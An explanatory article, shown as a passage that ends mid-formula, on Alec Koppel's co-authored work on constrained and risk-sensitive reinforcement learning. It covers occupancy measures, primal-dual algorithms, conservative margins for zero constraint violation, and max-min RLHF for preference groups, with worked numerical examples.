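# Alec Koppel's work on constrained and risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, and its link to language-model alignment

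## Koppel's research and the mathematics behind it

Alec Koppel researches optimization and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. Much of Koppel's work concerns problems where the program must earn a high expected reward while also respecting a safety limit or avoiding erratic behaviour. Since 2023, some of it has dealt with learning from human feedback, a standard way to fine-tune language models.

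Koppel received a doctorate in electrical and systems engineering from the University of Pennsylvania in 2017, under Alejandro Ribeiro. The thesis was on stochastic optimization (improving a solution using noisy samples of the objective instead of exact values) for systems of many agents. Koppel's 2024 curriculum vitae lists a post as a research scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory from September 2017 to September 2021, then nine months in supply-chain optimization at Amazon, and a post as research lead at JP Morgan's AI research group from June 2022. Koppel has since left JP Morgan. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists Koppel, a co-author, at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and notes that Koppel did the work while at JP Morgan. The trade outlet Executive Gov quoted Koppel as hoping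 the Army research would lead to autonomous robots that help soldiers with "exploration, reconnaissance and risk assessment".

Five of Koppel's joint papers lead from constrained control to language models. Kaiqing Zhang, Koppel, Hao Zhu and Tamer Başar published a convergence analysis of policy gradient methods in 2020. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Risk in the Dual Domain* (Junyu Zhang, Bedi and colleagues, 2020) added a risk penalty to the learner's objective. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) dealt with hard limits. *PARL* and *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues), both on human feedback, appeared at conferences in 2024.

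Koppel is not first author on any of the five papers. Amrit Singh Bedi co-wrote four of them, and Mengdi Wang of Princeton co-wrote three. Souradip Chakraborty and Furong Huang of the University of Maryland co-wrote both papers on human feedback, and Vaneet Aggarwal of Purdue co-wrote the paper on hard limits. These co-authors appear throughout Koppel's publication list, so the credit for any one result belongs to a group.

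### Decision processes and constraints

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of an agent that sees a state s, picks an action a, collects a reward r(s,a) and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

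Rewards that come later count for less. A reward t steps ahead has weight γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1; with γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. The value of a policy is the expected discounted total:

J(π) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The factor 1 − γ only rescales the total. If every single reward lies between 0 and 1, so does J.

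A constrained MDP (CMDP) has further quantities g₁, g₂ and so on, each with its own long-run value J₁(π), J₂(π), and the policy must keep all of these values at or above zero while it maximises J. Subtracting a nonzero limit from g puts it in this form. Bai and colleagues give the power budget of a wireless sensor network and the stability of a queue as examples, and mention power systems and autonomous vehicles as settings where a violation could be catastrophic. Because each constraint applies to an expectation, a policy can satisfy it and still have bad moments, or entire bad runs, if better ones make up for them.

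An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that picks one fixed action in each state, but the constraints in a CMDP may require the optimal policy to randomise.

### The occupancy measure

Finding that policy directly is awkward, because J is not a linear function of π. A change in the action probabilities at one state alters which states the agent reaches later, and the probabilities multiply along the path. The papers of 2020 and 2021 avoid the difficulty by changing the unknown. Instead of the policy they look for its occupancy measure,

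λ(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ · Prob(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

which is the discounted share of time that the agent spends on each state-action pair. These shares sum to 1. (Zhang and colleagues leave out the factor 1 − γ, so theirs sum to 1/(1 − γ); nothing of substance depends on it.)

The expected reward at step t is the sum, over all pairs, of the probability of being at that pair times its reward. Weighting by γᵗ and adding up over t gives

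J(π) = Σₛₐ λ(s,a) r(s,a)

so the value is linear in λ, and so is the long-run value of each constraint. Not every table of numbers that sums to 1 is the occupancy measure of some policy, though. The agent can only be in a state because it started there or because it arrived from somewhere, and this bookkeeping gives one equation for each state s′, with ρ as the distribution of starting states:

Σₐ λ(s′,a) = (1 − γ) ρ(s′) + γ Σₛₐ P(s′|s,a) λ(s,a)

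This is the flow constraint. Maximising Σ λr subject to the flow constraint, the limits Σ λgᵢ ≥ 0 and λ ≥ 0 is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve routinely even at large sizes. Its solution then yields a policy by simple division:

π(a|s) = λ(s,a) / Σₐ′ λ(s,a′)

The equivalence between the CMDP and this linear program is a standard result, which Bai and colleagues take from Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs.

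"Dual domain" in the title of the 2020 paper refers to the same program without the limits. A more familiar way to find an optimal policy is to assign each state a value v(s) and find the smallest values such that v(s) is at least r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) for every action. This is also a linear program. Every linear program has a dual, whose variables are weights on the constraints of the original, and here those weights are the occupancy measure.

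### An example with one state

A made-up case small enough to solve by hand shows why randomising can be necessary. Suppose there is one state and two actions, "fast" and "slow". Fast has reward 1 and constraint value −0.5; slow has reward 0.4 and constraint value +0.5. With a single state the flow constraint says only that λ(fast) + λ(slow) = 1. The limit is

−0.5 λ(fast) + 0.5 λ(slow) ≥ 0

which means λ(fast) ≤ 0.5. The reward is 0.4 + 0.6 λ(fast), so the best choice is λ(fast) = 0.5, and the best policy tosses a fair coin at each step and earns 0.7. Always going slow is allowed but earns only 0.4. Always going fast would earn 1 and break the limit.

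Another way to reach this answer is to add u times the constraint value to each reward, where u is a Lagrange multiplier. Fast is then worth 1 − 0.5u and slow is worth 0.4 + 0.5u. Fast is better when u is below 0.6, slow is better when u is above 0.6, and both are worth 0.7 when u is exactly 0.6. The correct multiplier therefore makes the agent indifferent between the two actions and doesn't determine the proportion in which to mix them. An algorithm that learned only the multiplier would still need to find that proportion to have a policy.

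### The primal-dual loop

For a general CMDP the same idea needs one price uᵢ ≥ 0 for each limit and one number v(s) for each state, the latter being the price on that state's flow equation. Adding every constraint to the objective at its price gives the Lagrangian:

L(λ,u,v) = (1 − γ) Σₛ ρ(s) v(s) + Σₛₐ λ(s,a) · [ r(s,a) + Σᵢ uᵢ gᵢ(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) − v(s) ]

The bracket is the reward of a pair, corrected for the constraints, plus the change in value from the move. The solution of the linear program is a saddle point of L, where λ maximizes L and u and v minimize it. Zhang and colleagues use no uᵢ and subtract a risk penalty computed from λ, while Bai and colleagues tighten each limit by a small margin. Otherwise the two papers use the same function.

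If the transition probabilities P were known, an ordinary solver would finish the job. Both papers suppose that they are unknown and that the learner has a generative model instead, a simulator that returns a sample next state and reward for whichever state-action pair the algorithm picks. Starting from a uniform λ, the loop then repeats these steps:

1. Mix λ with a little uniform sampling, ζ(s,a) = (1 − δ) λ(s,a) + δ/N, where N is the number of state-action pairs and δ a small constant. Draw one pair (s,a) from ζ, and one starting state from ρ.
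2. Query the simulator at (s,a) for a next state s′, and compute Z = r(s,a) + Σᵢ uᵢ gᵢ(s,a) + γ v(s′) − v(s). This is the bracket above with a single sample in place of the sum over next states.
3. Take a gradient step on u and v. The price uᵢ falls if the sampled pair has a positive gᵢ and rises if it has a negative one. If a price leaves a fixed bounded region, project it back to the nearest point inside.
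4. Multiply λ at the sampled pair by exp(β(Z − M)/ζ(s,a)), where β is a step size and M a constant.
5. Divide λ by its sum, so that it is a probability distribution again.

After T rounds, the algorithm returns the average of all the λ's, and the division formula turns that average into a policy. In the 2020 version, the fourth step also includes the slope of the risk penalty, which affects every entry of the table.

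The projection in step 3 relies on the Slater condition, which assumes that some policy satisfies every limit by a margin of φ. At that policy, the Lagrangian is at least φ times the sum of the multipliers uᵢ. The best achievable reward is at most 1, so multipliers far above 1/φ cannot be optimal. Bai and colleagues prove a bound of 2/φ on the optimal multipliers for their tightened problem and search a region twice as large.

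Step 4 is unusual because it does not add a multiple of the gradient to λ, as step 3 does for the prices. Each sample gives information about only one pair, so that update would require dividing by the probability ζ of drawing the pair to keep the gradient estimate right on average. A pair that comes up once in ten thousand draws would get a weight of ten thousand. A pair's contribution to the mean square of the gradient is ζ · (1/ζ)² = 1/ζ, which grows without limit as ζ shrinks, but the standard analysis of saddle-point methods needs the mean square to be bounded. The uniform mixing in step 1 caps the weight at N/δ, which is still enormous in any large problem.

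The multiplicative step uses a different measure of distance, the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The step is the exact solution to maximising L minus a KL penalty for moving away from the current λ. Under this measure, an error at a pair matters in proportion to λ(s,a), so the troublesome 1/ζ becomes λ/ζ. That ratio can't exceed 1/(1 − δ), because ζ includes (1 − δ)λ. The constant M also helps prevent a single lucky draw from blowing up an entry. It is large enough that Z − M is never positive, so the sampled pair always shrinks, by a lot if Z was poor and by a little if Z was good. The renormalising in step 5 then shifts the weight to the other pairs.

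Averaging addresses a different problem, oscillation, which the one-state example shows. While the multiplier is below 0.6, the loop shifts weight to fast, which breaks the limit and drives the multiplier up. Once the multiplier passes 0.6, the weight moves back to slow. The individual weightings λ can keep swinging, but their average approaches the even mixture. For the full loop, both papers prove that the distance from a saddle point, measured by the gap in L, shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. Because of the KL step, the number of samples needed grows only about linearly with N.

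The scheme predates both papers. Zhang and colleagues build on work by Yichen Chen and Mengdi Wang on ordinary MDPs, and Bai and colleagues also credit Wang. The two papers add the risk penalty and the tightened limits, along with proofs that the method still works with these changes.

The generative model is a strong assumption. Both papers describe their algorithms as "model-free" because they never estimate P, but the algorithms still need a simulator. The simulator can start from any state-action pair, so the learner never has to find its way to a rare state, and the dangerous actions it tries harm nobody. Zhang and colleagues call such simulators fairly common in control applications, which seems reasonable for a queue or a warehouse, but a robot learning on real ground doesn't have one.

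### Policy gradients and human feedback

The loop also keeps a table with an entry for every state-action pair. For a language model that is out of the question: with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts only ten tokens long. Large systems therefore write the policy as a function with adjustable parameters θ, usually a neural network, and improve θ by policy gradient. The basic formula is

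∇J(θ) = Σₛₐ λ(s,a) Q(s,a) ∇ log π(a|s)

where Q(s,a) is the expected discounted reward from taking a in s and following the policy afterwards. In words: raise the probability of an action in proportion to how well things go after it. The occupancy measure is still there, but nobody has to store it, since running the policy visits each pair about as often as λ prescribes.

Once the policy is written in terms of θ, the problem is no longer a linear program. J is generally not concave in θ, so a zero slope no longer proves that the policy is optimal. The example shows this even without its constraint. Let the probability of going fast be p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The slope of the reward in θ is then 0.6p(1 − p), which is 0.15 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.006 at p = 0.01, where the policy is much further from the best one. The 2020 paper by Kaiqing Zhang and co-authors studies how much policy gradient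 methods can guarantee despite this.

Language models raise a further difficulty, which is that nobody can write down the reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) estimates it from people's choices. In the version that Chakraborty and colleagues describe, the prompt x plays the part of the state and the whole response y that of the action. Training begins with ordinary supervised learning on good examples, which produces a reference model π_ref. People then see pairs of responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns a hidden reward r into the probability of each choice:

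Prob(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(y₁,x) / [ exp r(y₁,x) + exp r(y₂,x) ]

The probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. It is 50% if the rewards are equal, 73% if the first response's reward is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. Fitting the reward model means choosing the r that makes the choices people made as probable as possible.

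The last stage trains the policy to maximise

E[ r(y,x) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

which is the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. The penalty is there because the fitted r is only an estimate, and is least reliable on text unlike anything that people compared. If π could be any distribution at all, the exact solution would be π(y|x) proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(y,x)/β). Take two responses that the reference model finds equally likely, with rewards 1 apart. At β = 1 the trained model prefers the better one by 73 to 27, and at β = 0.1 by about 22,000 to 1.

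That solution has the same algebraic form as step 4 of the loop, an old distribution times the exponential of a score. But in the loop, the KL term limits the size of each step, its reference distribution changes along with λ, and its influence on the final answer fades as T grows. In RLHF, the reference model stays fixed and the KL penalty changes which policy is optimal.

The pipeline also assumes that a single reward r describes everyone who made a choice, and that the set of comparisons stays fixed while the policy changes. *MaxMin-RLHF* drops the single-reward assumption, and *PARL* drops the assumption of fixed comparisons.

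## Meeting safety constraints with zero violation

By 2021, several model-free algorithms for constrained MDPs were guaranteed, given enough samples, to learn a policy whose reward was within ε of the best permitted. The policy could still violate the constraints slightly, with each constraint value as low as −ε. Triple-Q, an algorithm that Wei, Liu and Ying published in 2021, removes this violation but needs a number of samples that grows as 1/ε⁵. Bai and colleagues remove it with a number that grows as 1/ε². At ε = 0.01, these factors are ten billion and ten thousand.

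The two methods aren't quite comparable, because Triple-Q learns by acting in its environment, while the newer method needs a simulator. Also, 1/ε⁵ was the best rate only among model-free methods. Algorithms that do estimate the transition probabilities had already combined zero violation with a rate of 1/ε², and Bai and colleagues list one in their comparison table.

### Tightening the limit

The remedy is to aim for slightly more than the limit requires. Bai and colleagues replace each constraint Jᵢ(π) ≥ 0 by

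Jᵢ(π) ≥ κ

where κ is a small positive number, the conservative margin, and run the primal-dual loop on this tighter problem. The loop still makes errors, but if κ exceeds them the policy stays on the right side of the original limit. Akhtar, Bedi and Rajawat had used the same device for online convex optimization, where there are no states to keep track of. (A log-barrier penalty, which the next section covers, is another way to keep a policy inside its limits.)

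In the one-state example, the original limit allowed the agent to go fast at most half the time. With κ = 0.1, the limit tightens to 0.5 − λ(fast) ≥ 0.1, so λ(fast) can be at most 0.4, and the best reward drops from 0.70 to 0.64. If learning errors then push λ(fast) up to 0.45, the policy violates the tightened limit but still meets the original one with 0.05 to spare.

The hard part is choosing the margin κ, which must be large enough to cover the errors without giving up more reward than necessary. The errors shrink as samples accumulate, so κ should shrink with them.

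### Why the margin is enough

The proof starts from a Slater policy, which satisfies every constraint with slack φ. Bai and colleagues keep κ below φ/2, so this policy still has slack of at least φ/2 in the tightened problem. This bounds the sum of the optimal multipliers uᵢ by 2/φ. The state prices v are then the values of an ordinary MDP with reward r + Σᵢ uᵢgᵢ. This reward is at most 1 + 2/φ in absolute value, so no price exceeds (1 + 2/φ)/(1 − γ).

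The reward lost by tightening the constraints can be bounded by mixing the occupancy measures of two policies, with weight 1 − κ/φ on the best policy for the original problem and κ/φ on the Slater policy. The flow equations are linear, so the mixture is also a valid occupancy measure. Its constraint values are at least (κ/φ) · φ = κ, so it is feasible for the tightened problem, and its reward is at most κ/φ below the original optimum. In the example, always going slow has constraint value 0.5, so φ is 0.5. The mixture puts weight 0.2 on always going slow, which gives exactly λ(fast) = 0.4. The bound allows a loss of 0.2, while the true loss is 0.06, because the proof assumes in effect that the Slater policy might have zero reward.

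After T rounds, the expected gap in the Lagrangian is at most

ε = c · √( I |S||A| log(|S||A|) / T ) / ((1 − γ) φ)

where I is the number of constraints, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and c is a constant. A small gap doesn't yet separate the error in reward from the error in the constraints. The averaged λ might even earn more than the best permitted policy by breaking a limit. But the optimal multipliers cap what a breach can earn, at 2/φ per unit. The loop searches multipliers up to twice that size, so a breach always costs more in the Lagrangian than it brings in, and a small gap therefore forces the breach to be small as well. Bai and colleagues obtain three bounds from this, all in expectation:

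- The reward of the averaged λ is within ε of the tightened optimum.
- Each constraint value falls short of κ by at most εφ.
- The errors in the flow equations add up to at most (1 − γ)εφ.

At the smallest T that the theorem allows for a given ε, the margin κ is 2εφ. The learning error uses up εφ of this, so the averaged λ satisfies the original constraint with εφ to spare.

The spare εφ is needed because the averaged λ slightly violates the flow equations, so it is not the occupancy measure of any policy. Dividing its entries as usual still yields a policy, but that policy's true occupancy measure differs slightly from λ. A flow mismatch at one step carries over to later steps with weights γ, γ², and so on. Together with the initial weight of 1, these add up to 1/(1 − γ), which cancels the 1 − γ in the third bound. The policy's true constraint value therefore differs from that of λ by at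 most εφ, the amount in reserve, so it is at least zero.

The reward pays for all of this. Learning costs ε, tightening costs κ/φ = 2ε, and the passage to a policy costs at most another ε. Running the algorithm with ε/4 in place of ε brings the total back to ε and multiplies the samples by 16. The final requirement is of the order

T ~ I |S||A| log(|S||A|) / ((1 − γ)² φ² ε²)

Halving the Slater room φ quadruples the samples, as does halving ε.

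### The queue experiment and two extensions

Bai and colleagues tested the algorithm on a queue with room for L = 5 customers. In each time slot, the controller picks a service rate a (the probability of finishing with one customer) between 0.2 and 0.8 and an arrival rate b between 0.4 and 0.7. The reward is 5 minus the number of customers waiting. One constraint function, 3 − 10a, keeps the average service rate at or below 0.3. The other, 1.2 − 8(1 − b)², stops the controller from keeping the queue short by turning customers away. The discount factor was 0.5, φ was 0.2, and each of 200 runs lasted 100,000 rounds.

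The queueing problem has two constraints and about 96 state-action pairs, from six queue lengths and 16 combinations of rates. Bai and colleagues set c to 0.02, so their formula gives κ ≈ 0.0075 and ε ≈ 0.019. With κ as the margin, the constraint values averaged over the runs ended strictly above zero, and the reward was similar to that of the same algorithm with κ = 0.

This is weak evidence for the theorem itself. The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and constraint functions between −1 and 1, but the queue's rewards run up to 5 and its service constraint goes down to −5. Dividing the constraint by 5 would bring it into range but would also divide its Slater room by 5. The choice of c matters even more. The proof's explicit constants would put c in the hundreds, and the theorem would then apply to this queue only after roughly a trillion samples. The experiment does show that a far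 smaller margin than the proof can justify was enough in practice.

Koppel also co-authored the journal version, *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2023). It allows the objective and constraints to be any concave functions of λ that do not change too steeply. An example is the entropy of the states an agent visits, which rewards even exploration. The old sampling scheme would give biased gradients for such functions, so the new one samples only the transitions and computes the rest exactly. The κ argument still applies, but the number of samples also depends on how steep the functions are.

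The journal version reruns the queue 100 times with slightly looser constraints. The constraint values settled just below zero without a margin and just above zero with one. The journal version also adds a random MDP with 100 states and a 15 × 15 grid with a wall that has two openings, the quicker of which is forbidden. In both, the margin reduced the reward slightly and improved the constraint value considerably. The grid is an odd test of the theory, though, because crossing the forbidden cell scores −1 and nothing scores above zero. No policy can therefore have a positive constraint value, so the Slater condition fails and no policy can satisfy the tightened constraint.

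*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal, 2022) uses a variant of policy gradient to extend the margin from tables to neural networks and other parametrised policies. The method needs about 1/ε⁴ samples, and its reward guarantee holds only up to an error that depends on how well the chosen family of policies can represent a good one. Koppel is not an author of this paper.

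### What "zero" covers

The theorem guarantees that the final policy's expected constraint value is at least zero, where the expectation is over repetitions of the whole learning process. Suppose that in the one-state example, nine runs in ten return a policy that goes fast 40% of the time, and the tenth returns one that goes fast 60% of the time. Their constraint values are 0.1 and −0.1, so the average over runs is 0.08. This satisfies the theorem's condition, but deploying the tenth policy would break the limit.

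The theorem also doesn't rule out bad runs by a policy that meets the constraint. The 40% policy goes fast four times in a row about once in every 40 attempts. If four fast steps in a row would wreck the machine, the problem needs a different constraint, whatever the value of κ.

The guarantee also does not cover behaviour during training. It applies to the policy derived from the average of all the λ's, and individual λ's may violate the limit by a wide margin. This is harmless in a simulator. The user must also supply a value for φ, which sets the step sizes and the region in which the loop searches for multipliers. Underestimating φ is safe but requires more samples, while overestimating it may exclude the correct multipliers from the search.

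Protection during training requires a different kind of algorithm and more prior knowledge. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, assume that the learner starts with a policy known to be strictly safe. The learner repeats this policy until it has enough data to be confident that other policies are safe too. From then on, it picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those whose pessimistic cost estimates satisfy the constraint. With high probability, every policy it runs in training satisfies the constraint. This guarantee is much stronger than Bai and colleagues', but it too applies to each policy's expected cost, not to every episode.

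The drawback is that the number of samples needed grows with the cube of the number of states instead of linearly. When the learner knows only that a safe policy exists and how safe it is, Liu and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, that the total violation stays below a constant however long training lasts. Episodes under the limit can offset episodes over it in that total.

### What strictness costs

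Bai and colleagues also analyse their algorithm with κ = 0, which allows a violation of ε, and the order of the sample count is the same. This makes zero violation look almost free. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, showed that it isn't. On the scale used here, where values lie between 0 and 1, their bounds for learning with a simulator are, up to logarithms,

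- |S||A| / ((1 − γ) ε²) if the policy may violate the constraint by ε,
- |S||A| / ((1 − γ) φ² ε²) if it may not.

The smaller sample count is the same as for an MDP with no constraints. Vaswani and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches the larger count, so in the worst case no algorithm can reliably return a strictly feasible policy with fewer samples. Requiring strict feasibility therefore multiplies the number of samples needed by 1/φ², which is 25 for φ = 0.2 and 10,000 for φ = 0.01.

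The reason is that a small error in estimating a constraint value can make the best policy appear to violate the constraint. Avoiding that policy may then lower the reward by as much as the error divided by φ. To keep this loss below ε, the learner must estimate the constraint value to within about εφ, the same quantity that sets the margin in the earlier proof. The number of samples needed therefore grows as 1/(εφ)².

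The algorithm of Bai and colleagues does well against this lower bound. Its sample count exceeds the bound by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99, and by further factors of the number of constraints and a logarithm. The version without a margin uses more samples than it needs to because its count has an unnecessary dependence on φ². Their 2021 comparison table left φ out of the sample counts, but the 2023 table includes it.

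Vaswani and colleagues reach their bounds with a model-based method. It samples every state-action pair equally often, estimates the transition probabilities, tightens the constraint by a margin proportional to εφ, and solves a series of ordinary MDPs with changing multipliers. The guarantee holds with high probability for a single run, so the method would rarely return the unlucky tenth policy. They also show how to estimate φ to within a factor of two from extra samples, so the user doesn't need to know it in advance. The extra 1/φ² for strict constraints also appears in the upper bounds of *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025), where the agent maximises its long-run average reward without discounting.

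*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) shows that the simulator is also unnecessary. Its learner gathers data only by playing episodes of H steps from the start. It needs about |S||A|H³/ε² episodes if small violations are acceptable and |S||A|H⁵/(φ²ε²) if they are not, where ε and φ now refer to totals over an episode. The zero-violation count matches the lower bound for learners with a simulator. The method is again model-based and takes φ as an input. Its guarantee holds with high probability and applies to a final policy that mixes all the policies from training. During training, the method underestimates costs to explore, so the policies it tries can break the limit.

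## Risk measured over long-run behaviour, and the worst-off group in MaxMin-RLHF

A limit on an expected value still permits bad runs. One way to discourage them is to have the agent maximise its expected total reward minus a penalty on the variance of that total. This makes the problem much harder, because Bellman's principle of optimality no longer holds. Under that principle, the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the agent has reached, so standard algorithms can compute each state's value from the values of its successors.

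For example, suppose a fair coin toss sends the agent to one of two states. The first gives no reward, and the second lets the agent choose a certain reward of 1 or 0.5. The objective is the mean minus twice the variance. Before the toss, the plan to take 1 has mean 0.5 and variance 0.25, so it scores 0. The plan to take 0.5 has mean 0.25 and variance 0.0625, so it scores 0.125 and is the better plan. But if the agent reaches the second state, no uncertainty remains and 1 is the better choice. The objective is time-inconsistent because the best action in one state depends on what would have happened in the other.

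Earlier methods modified Bellman's equation or searched directly over policies. Zhang and colleagues wrote that none of these methods finds a near-optimal policy in polynomial time, even in a finite MDP. They changed the definition of risk instead. The occupancy measure λ already describes a policy's long-run behaviour, so they made the penalty a function of λ:

maximise Σₛₐ λ(s,a) r(s,a) − c ρ(λ)

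subject to the usual flow constraint. They call ρ the caution, and the number c > 0 sets its weight. If ρ is convex, meaning that a mixture of two λ's never has a higher penalty than the average of their penalties, every local optimum is global and the primal-dual loop can find one. The policy again comes from λ by division.

The method chooses one policy at the start and never needs a recursion over states, so it avoids time-inconsistency but does not eliminate it. An agent that solved the problem again halfway through a run could still arrive at a different policy. Zhang and colleagues left the Bellman equations for caution to future work.

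### Four kinds of caution

The first kind is a log barrier. To keep the agent in a safe set of states for more than a share 1 − δ of the time, the penalty is

ρ(λ) = −log( λ(safe set) − (1 − δ) )

which grows without limit as the share falls towards 1 − δ. The same device works for any limit on a long-run value. In the one-state example, where the limit was λ(fast) ≤ 0.5, a barrier with c = 0.06 leads to λ(fast) = 0.4, exactly the policy that the margin κ = 0.1 produced.

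Peak risk is the largest of several risks, such as the share of time the agent spends in the danger zone it visits most. It also covers an agent that has several tasks and is evaluated on its worst one. If task j has reward rⱼ, the penalty is the largest of the values −Σ λrⱼ.

A third option is the KL divergence from a prior occupancy measure, perhaps one estimated from demonstrations. It penalises long-run behaviour that differs from the prior. All three penalties are convex, provided that each risk included in the peak risk is convex.

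Variance is not. Here it means the variance of the reward at a single step, with the state-action pair drawn from λ:

ρ(λ) = Σ λr² − (Σ λr)²

A policy that always earns 0 and one that always earns 1 both have zero variance, but an even mixture of their λ's has variance 0.25. Zhang and colleagues therefore introduced a second distribution μ and replaced the variance with

(Σ λr)² − 2 (Σ μr)(Σ λr) + Σ μr²

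plus a penalty on the squared distance between μ and λ. When μ equals λ, the expression is the variance. With μ fixed, the problem is convex in λ and the primal-dual loop applies; with λ fixed, the best μ has a closed form. Alternating between the two leads to an approximately stationary point, where small changes no longer help. That point need not be the best solution, and the surrogate only approximates the original problem.

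The variance of single rewards also doesn't measure the variance of the total reward. An agent that alternates between 0 and 1 has about the same per-step variance as one that tosses a coin at the start and then earns all 0s or all 1s, but only the second agent's total is uncertain.

The difficulty arises because λ is an average over runs. Suppose a policy spends half of its runs entirely in one danger zone and the other half entirely in another. Its peak exposure under λ is 0.5, but its peak exposure in each run is 1. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes the objective for infinitely many runs from the objective for a single run, and compares their optimal policies on tasks that include a risk-averse one. The single-run objective is the relevant one for a user who will deploy the agent only once.

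### The price of caution, and the grid experiments

For convex caution, Zhang and colleagues proved that the number of samples needed is of the order

T ~ |S||A| log(|S||A|) (1 + 2cσ)² / ((1 − γ)² ε²)

on the scale used here, where the expected reward lies between 0 and 1. The number σ is the steepest slope of ρ in any single entry of λ. The bound resembles the one for hard limits, with (1 + 2cσ)² in place of the number of constraints divided by φ². For peak exposure to danger zones σ is 1, so c = 1 multiplies the samples by 9 and c = 10 multiplies them by 441.

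The other convex penalties are less convenient. The slope of the KL penalty becomes infinite as an entry of λ approaches zero, so Zhang and colleagues set a minimum value for the entries, perhaps as low as 10⁻¹⁵. With that minimum, the slope can reach about 35, and at c = 1 the factor is about 5,000. A log barrier has an infinite slope at its limit, so the theorem covers it only if something else keeps λ away from that limit.

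The experiments used a 10 × 10 grid with four moves. In the first experiment, the agent could reach its goal by two routes, one of which passed close to cells with strongly negative rewards. The ordinary policy took that route, while the policy with a variance penalty avoided it. Over 100 simulated runs, the cautious policy's total return had a similar mean and a lower variance. This result is useful because the penalty does not directly control the variance of the total return.

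The second experiment tested the KL penalty. An agent first learned a policy on a grid where one region had a reward of −5, other cells had 0.3 and the goal had 1. Zhang and colleagues then raised the region's reward to 0, made the moves more reliable and used the old policy as the prior. The agent with the prior still avoided the region and learned faster than an agent without one, which went through it. They compared the continued avoidance to a mouse that refuses food after the electric shocks have stopped. Avoiding the region was still useful because its reward remained lower than that of its surroundings. The experiment doesn't show how much such a prior would hurt performance if the formerly dangerous region became the best place to be.

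The learner again explores in a simulator, where it also tries dangerous actions, so the method produces a cautious policy but does not make exploration safe. Zhang and colleagues published a journal version in June 2021.

### From several tasks to several groups

Maximising reward under the peak risk for several tasks, without the separate term for expected reward, means maximising the smallest of the values Σ λrⱼ. With groups of people in place of tasks, this is the objective that Chakraborty and colleagues presented in 2024:

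max over π of min over u of { E[ r_u(y,x) ] − β KL( π ‖ π_ref ) }

where r_u is the reward of group u. Its KL penalty also has a counterpart in the 2020 paper. If a prompt is the state and a whole response is the action, the policy has no influence on which prompts arrive. The KL divergence between two occupancy measures is then exactly the KL divergence between the policies, averaged over prompts. In longer problems the two differ, because the occupancy measure also depends on where the policy steers the agent.

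The two papers share three authors, including Koppel, and an appendix to *MaxMin-RLHF* applies max-min to a grid world in which a vehicle delivers goods to two groups. But *MaxMin-RLHF* cites *PARL* and not the caution paper. It takes its objective from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, under which society should maximise the utility of its worst-off member, and it credits that rule to Amartya Sen. The two approaches are therefore similar in form, but *MaxMin-RLHF* doesn't document that its approach came from the earlier paper.

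The fast and slow actions illustrate the objective. Suppose that 90% of people get a reward of 1 from fast and 0.4 from slow, while the other 10% get 0.2 from fast and 0.8 from slow. The average reward is 0.92 for fast and 0.44 for slow, so a policy that maximises the average always goes fast and leaves the minority with 0.2. A policy that goes fast with probability p gives the majority 0.4 + 0.6p and the minority 0.8 − 0.6p. The smaller of these is largest when they are equal, at p = 1/3, where both groups get 0.6.

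Equalising the two groups' rewards lowers the average from 0.92 to 0.6, and for each person who gains 0.4, nine people lose 0.4. The max-min calculation doesn't use group sizes, so the result would be the same if the minority were one person in a million. *Projection Optimization* (2025) treats max-min as the extreme case, p = −∞, of a family of aggregation rules with a parameter p, and less extreme values of p give compromises. With p = −1 and weights of 90 for the majority and 10 for the minority, the policy in the example goes fast five times in six, which gives the majority 0.9 and the minority 0.3.

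### What a single reward model gets wrong

Ordinary RLHF does not maximise the average reward either, because it averages preferences rather than rewards. In the example, under the Bradley-Terry formula, the majority chooses fast 65% of the time and the minority 35%. Fast therefore wins 62% of the pooled comparisons, and a reward model fitted to them scores it 0.475 higher. The true average difference is 0.48, so the distinction hardly matters in this case.

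The fitted reward and the average reward can rank the options differently when some people feel strongly. If the minority's rewards were 10 apart instead of 0.6, slow would have the higher average reward. But a person can only choose slow every time, which lowers the share of comparisons that fast wins only to 58%, so the fitted reward would still favour fast. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that a policy trained on pooled labels optimises "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences".

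Chakraborty and colleagues proved a lower bound on the resulting error. They assumed that each reward is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response, with weights φ* for the pooled model and φ_u* for group u. (This φ has nothing to do with the Slater room.) Then

‖φ* − φ_u*‖ ≥ ε (1 − η(u)) / (4D)

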